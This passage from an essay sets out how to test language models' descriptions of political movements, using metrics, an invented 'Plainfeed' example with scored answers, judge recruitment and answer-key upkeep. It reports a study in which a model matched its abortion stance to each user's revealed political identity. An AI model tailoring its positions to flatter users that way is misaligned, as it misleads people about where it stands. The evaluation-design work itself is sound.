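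Both kinds of variation can change a model's answers. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), every model changed its stance on at least one issue when only the wording of the question changed. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk before asking about a topic. On abortion, GPT took a position that matched each user's. Claude took a position for 35% of strongly conservative users and for almost nobody else. An audit that discarded refusals would have missed that difference, so a test of descriptions should record refusals too.

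These studies measured the models' own positions, so descriptions need a separate test.

Stability across movements is harder to measure, because accurate descriptions of two movements will differ. One solution is to ask for advice about switching between them. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, told 20 models that a user had always belonged to one religion and felt drawn to another. They covered all 182 ordered pairs of 14 religions, and a grader rated each answer from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). If J is the average rating when people want to join a religion and L is the average when they want to leave it, then

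asymmetry = the average of |J − L| over all the religions

On average, the models favoured Catholics, Bahá'ís and Sikhs, and disfavoured atheists, agnostics and Jehovah's Witnesses. Israelsen and colleagues don't call this bias, since religions differ in ways that could justify different advice. The same caution applies to movements, because a model has good reason to encourage someone to leave a group that attacks people.

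A more direct check is to compare a model's errors across movements. If its calibration error averages 5 points for left-wing movements and 15 for right-wing ones, that is a double standard even if every description is polite. Researchers should first match the movements by how much has been written about them, because a model will probably make larger errors about obscure ones.

### Two answers, scored

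Suppose people online use the name "Plainfeed" for the view that social media should show posts in date order. A 2026 survey of 1,000 of them finds four factions: 35% only change their own settings, 30% want a law that makes platforms offer date order, 25% want to build new apps and oppose such a law, and 10% want everyone to leave social media. Two models describe the movement and give links for their claims.

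*Answer A, written for illustration:*

> Plainfeed is an online movement of people who want social media to show posts in date order, so that users decide what they see. Most want a law that makes platforms offer this, because they doubt companies will do it by choice. Some would rather build better apps than wait for politicians, some just change their own settings to save time, and a few want everyone to quit because they find any feed addictive. Critics say date order rewards whoever posts most.

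*Answer B, written for illustration:*

> Plainfeed is a name for people who want social media posts in date order. In a 2026 survey of 1,000 people who use the name, 35% only changed their own settings, 30% wanted a law requiring platforms to offer date order, 25% wanted to build new apps and opposed a law, and 10% wanted everyone to leave social media. Critics disagree with Plainfeed.

Here are some invented but plausible results:

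| Check | Answer A | Answer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | 4 of 4 positions | 4 of 4 positions |
| Calibration error | 17.5 points | 0 points |
| Attribution | 5 of 6 claims (83%) | 5 of 5 claims (100%) |
| Recognition, lowest group | 75% | 30% |
| Stability, extra movement | 2 points | 5 points |

Answer A reads better, and judges like it because it gives each group's reasons. Answer B gives no reasons, and critics are the least satisfied with it because it leaves out their objections.

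But after reading Answer A, people estimate that 65% of adherents want a law, 15% want to build apps, 15% change their settings and 5% want everyone to quit. These estimates are wrong by 35, 10, 20 and 5 points, an average of 17.5. Someone who knew only that there were four factions and guessed 25% for each would be wrong by an average of 7.5 points, so Answer A leaves readers with worse estimates than that guess. It also loses a point for attribution, because the article it links for "most want a law" gives no number. Its stability score is good, but only because the model makes the same mistake of writing "most" nearly every time.

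### Why a single total would hide this

A developer might combine the checks by converting each one to a score out of 100 (for calibration error and extra movement, 100 minus the value) and averaging the scores. Answer A would average 88 and Answer B 85, so a developer who saw only the averages would choose Answer A, which contains the invented majority.

The ranking also depends on an arbitrary choice of formula for scoring calibration. If the developer instead measured how much an answer improved on the equal guess, Answer A's calibration score would be negative, and the answer would fall far behind.

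Combined failure rates have a similar problem, because developers can't tell from them which kind of failure they need to fix. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports Forum AI's finding that chatbots' answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time". Just under 36% of the answers contained a factual error, so more than half failed only on bias or source selection, which require different remedies from factual errors.

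It is better to report all five scores and set a minimum for each. For example, no answer should pass if its calibration is worse than that of the equal guess. The separate scores also show that Answer A needs the survey's figures and Answer B needs the adherents' and critics' reasons.

### Choosing movements

A test should include movements from the left and the right, and some that fit neither, such as effective accelerationism. Researchers can look for movements of different political leanings that are similar in size, age and record of violence. If every left-wing movement in the test is peaceful and every right-wing one is violent, the results can't show whether a model treats the two sides differently or just describes violence accurately. The test should also include some labels given by outsiders as well as names that movements chose for themselves.

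The set should also include movements outside the United States, such as France's yellow vests, Nigeria's #EndSARS campaign against police abuse, and the Milk Tea Alliance of democracy activists in several Asian countries. Judging descriptions of these movements takes local knowledge. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human Rights Topics* used experts in 15 countries to assess how eight chatbots described contested topics, and a test of movement descriptions could also use local experts.

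A test limited to movements that someone has already surveyed would cover mostly large, notorious or American ones, which models probably describe best. Available data similarly limited Attia and Chudziak, who chose Japan and South Korea because no other non-Western Asian democracies had enough coded elections. They remark that benchmarks tend to cover subjects where somebody has paid for an answer key.

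### Finding judges

Brand and colleagues found their judges through an online panel that already recorded whether people were vegan or had voted for Brexit. Few panels ask about small movements, and many adherents distrust researchers. Some will expect a hostile article or fear losing their jobs if their names get out.

It should help to let judges take part under a pseudonym, show them the questions in advance, pay them regardless of their answers, and promise to publish the results. Researchers should recruit through several routes, such as a forum, a newsletter and friends of adherents, so that no single administrator controls who takes part. They should also report how many people in each faction refused, because if only the friendliest tenth agrees to judge, their approval is weak evidence about the rest.

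Factions may reject each other. For example, Plainfeed's app builders might say that anyone who wants a law isn't really part of the movement. Researchers should still include both factions if both use the movement's name, and have each judge the description of its own views. The answer key should also record that the builders reject the other faction, because that disagreement is a fact about the movement.

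Impostors are a harder problem, since paid studies attract people who lie to qualify, and opponents may want to sabotage the results. Quizzing applicants on the movement's beliefs won't keep impostors out. In the British study, more than half of the imitated reasons passed, even though the imitators had no financial incentive to succeed. Researchers can screen more safely by asking about many movements at once, so that applicants can't tell which one qualifies, and by checking whether applicants' accounts used the movement's name before the study began. The account check also excludes adherents who never post, so researchers can admit some people without it and report the results with and without them.

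Panels are slow and expensive to use for every new model. A developer could instead train an automated judge on adherents' ratings. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) took this approach with pictures of communities, and its scorers matched community members' ratings significantly better than conventional automated measures did. An automated judge for movements would reflect the tastes of whichever adherents had volunteered, so the developer would need to bring in new people regularly to check it.

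### Missing surveys and old answer keys

Most movements have never been surveyed, so nobody can calculate a model's calibration error on them. Graders can still check whether an answer goes beyond the available evidence. For example, they would fail "Most adherents want a law" if no source supports it, but pass "I know of no survey, but several organisers want a law."

Testers can also check a model without an answer key by asking it how common each view is, one at a time, then asking separately which is the most common. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong. But consistent answers can still be wrong. In Attia and Chudziak's study, the models' separate placements agreed with their direct comparisons 86% of the time, even though most of the placements were wrong.

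Answer keys also go out of date. Attia and Chudziak's key came from elections in 2020 and 2021, so a model could have lost marks for knowing a party's current programme. Researchers should include the date of the evidence in each question, as in "What did Plainfeed's supporters want in 2026?" They can ask separately what supporters want now, and a good answer will include the survey's age. They should also decide in advance when a key expires, perhaps after two years or as soon as the movement splits.

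Models also change, and newer ones aren't always better. CEFE-AI asked models 1,300 questions about the history and doctrine of the Latter-day Saints and found that newer models didn't always score higher. Timoneda compared two versions of Grok and found that the newer one had stopped accommodating liberal users on abortion but still accommodated conservative ones. A developer therefore needs to repeat the test for every release, and should keep some of the movements used in the test secret.
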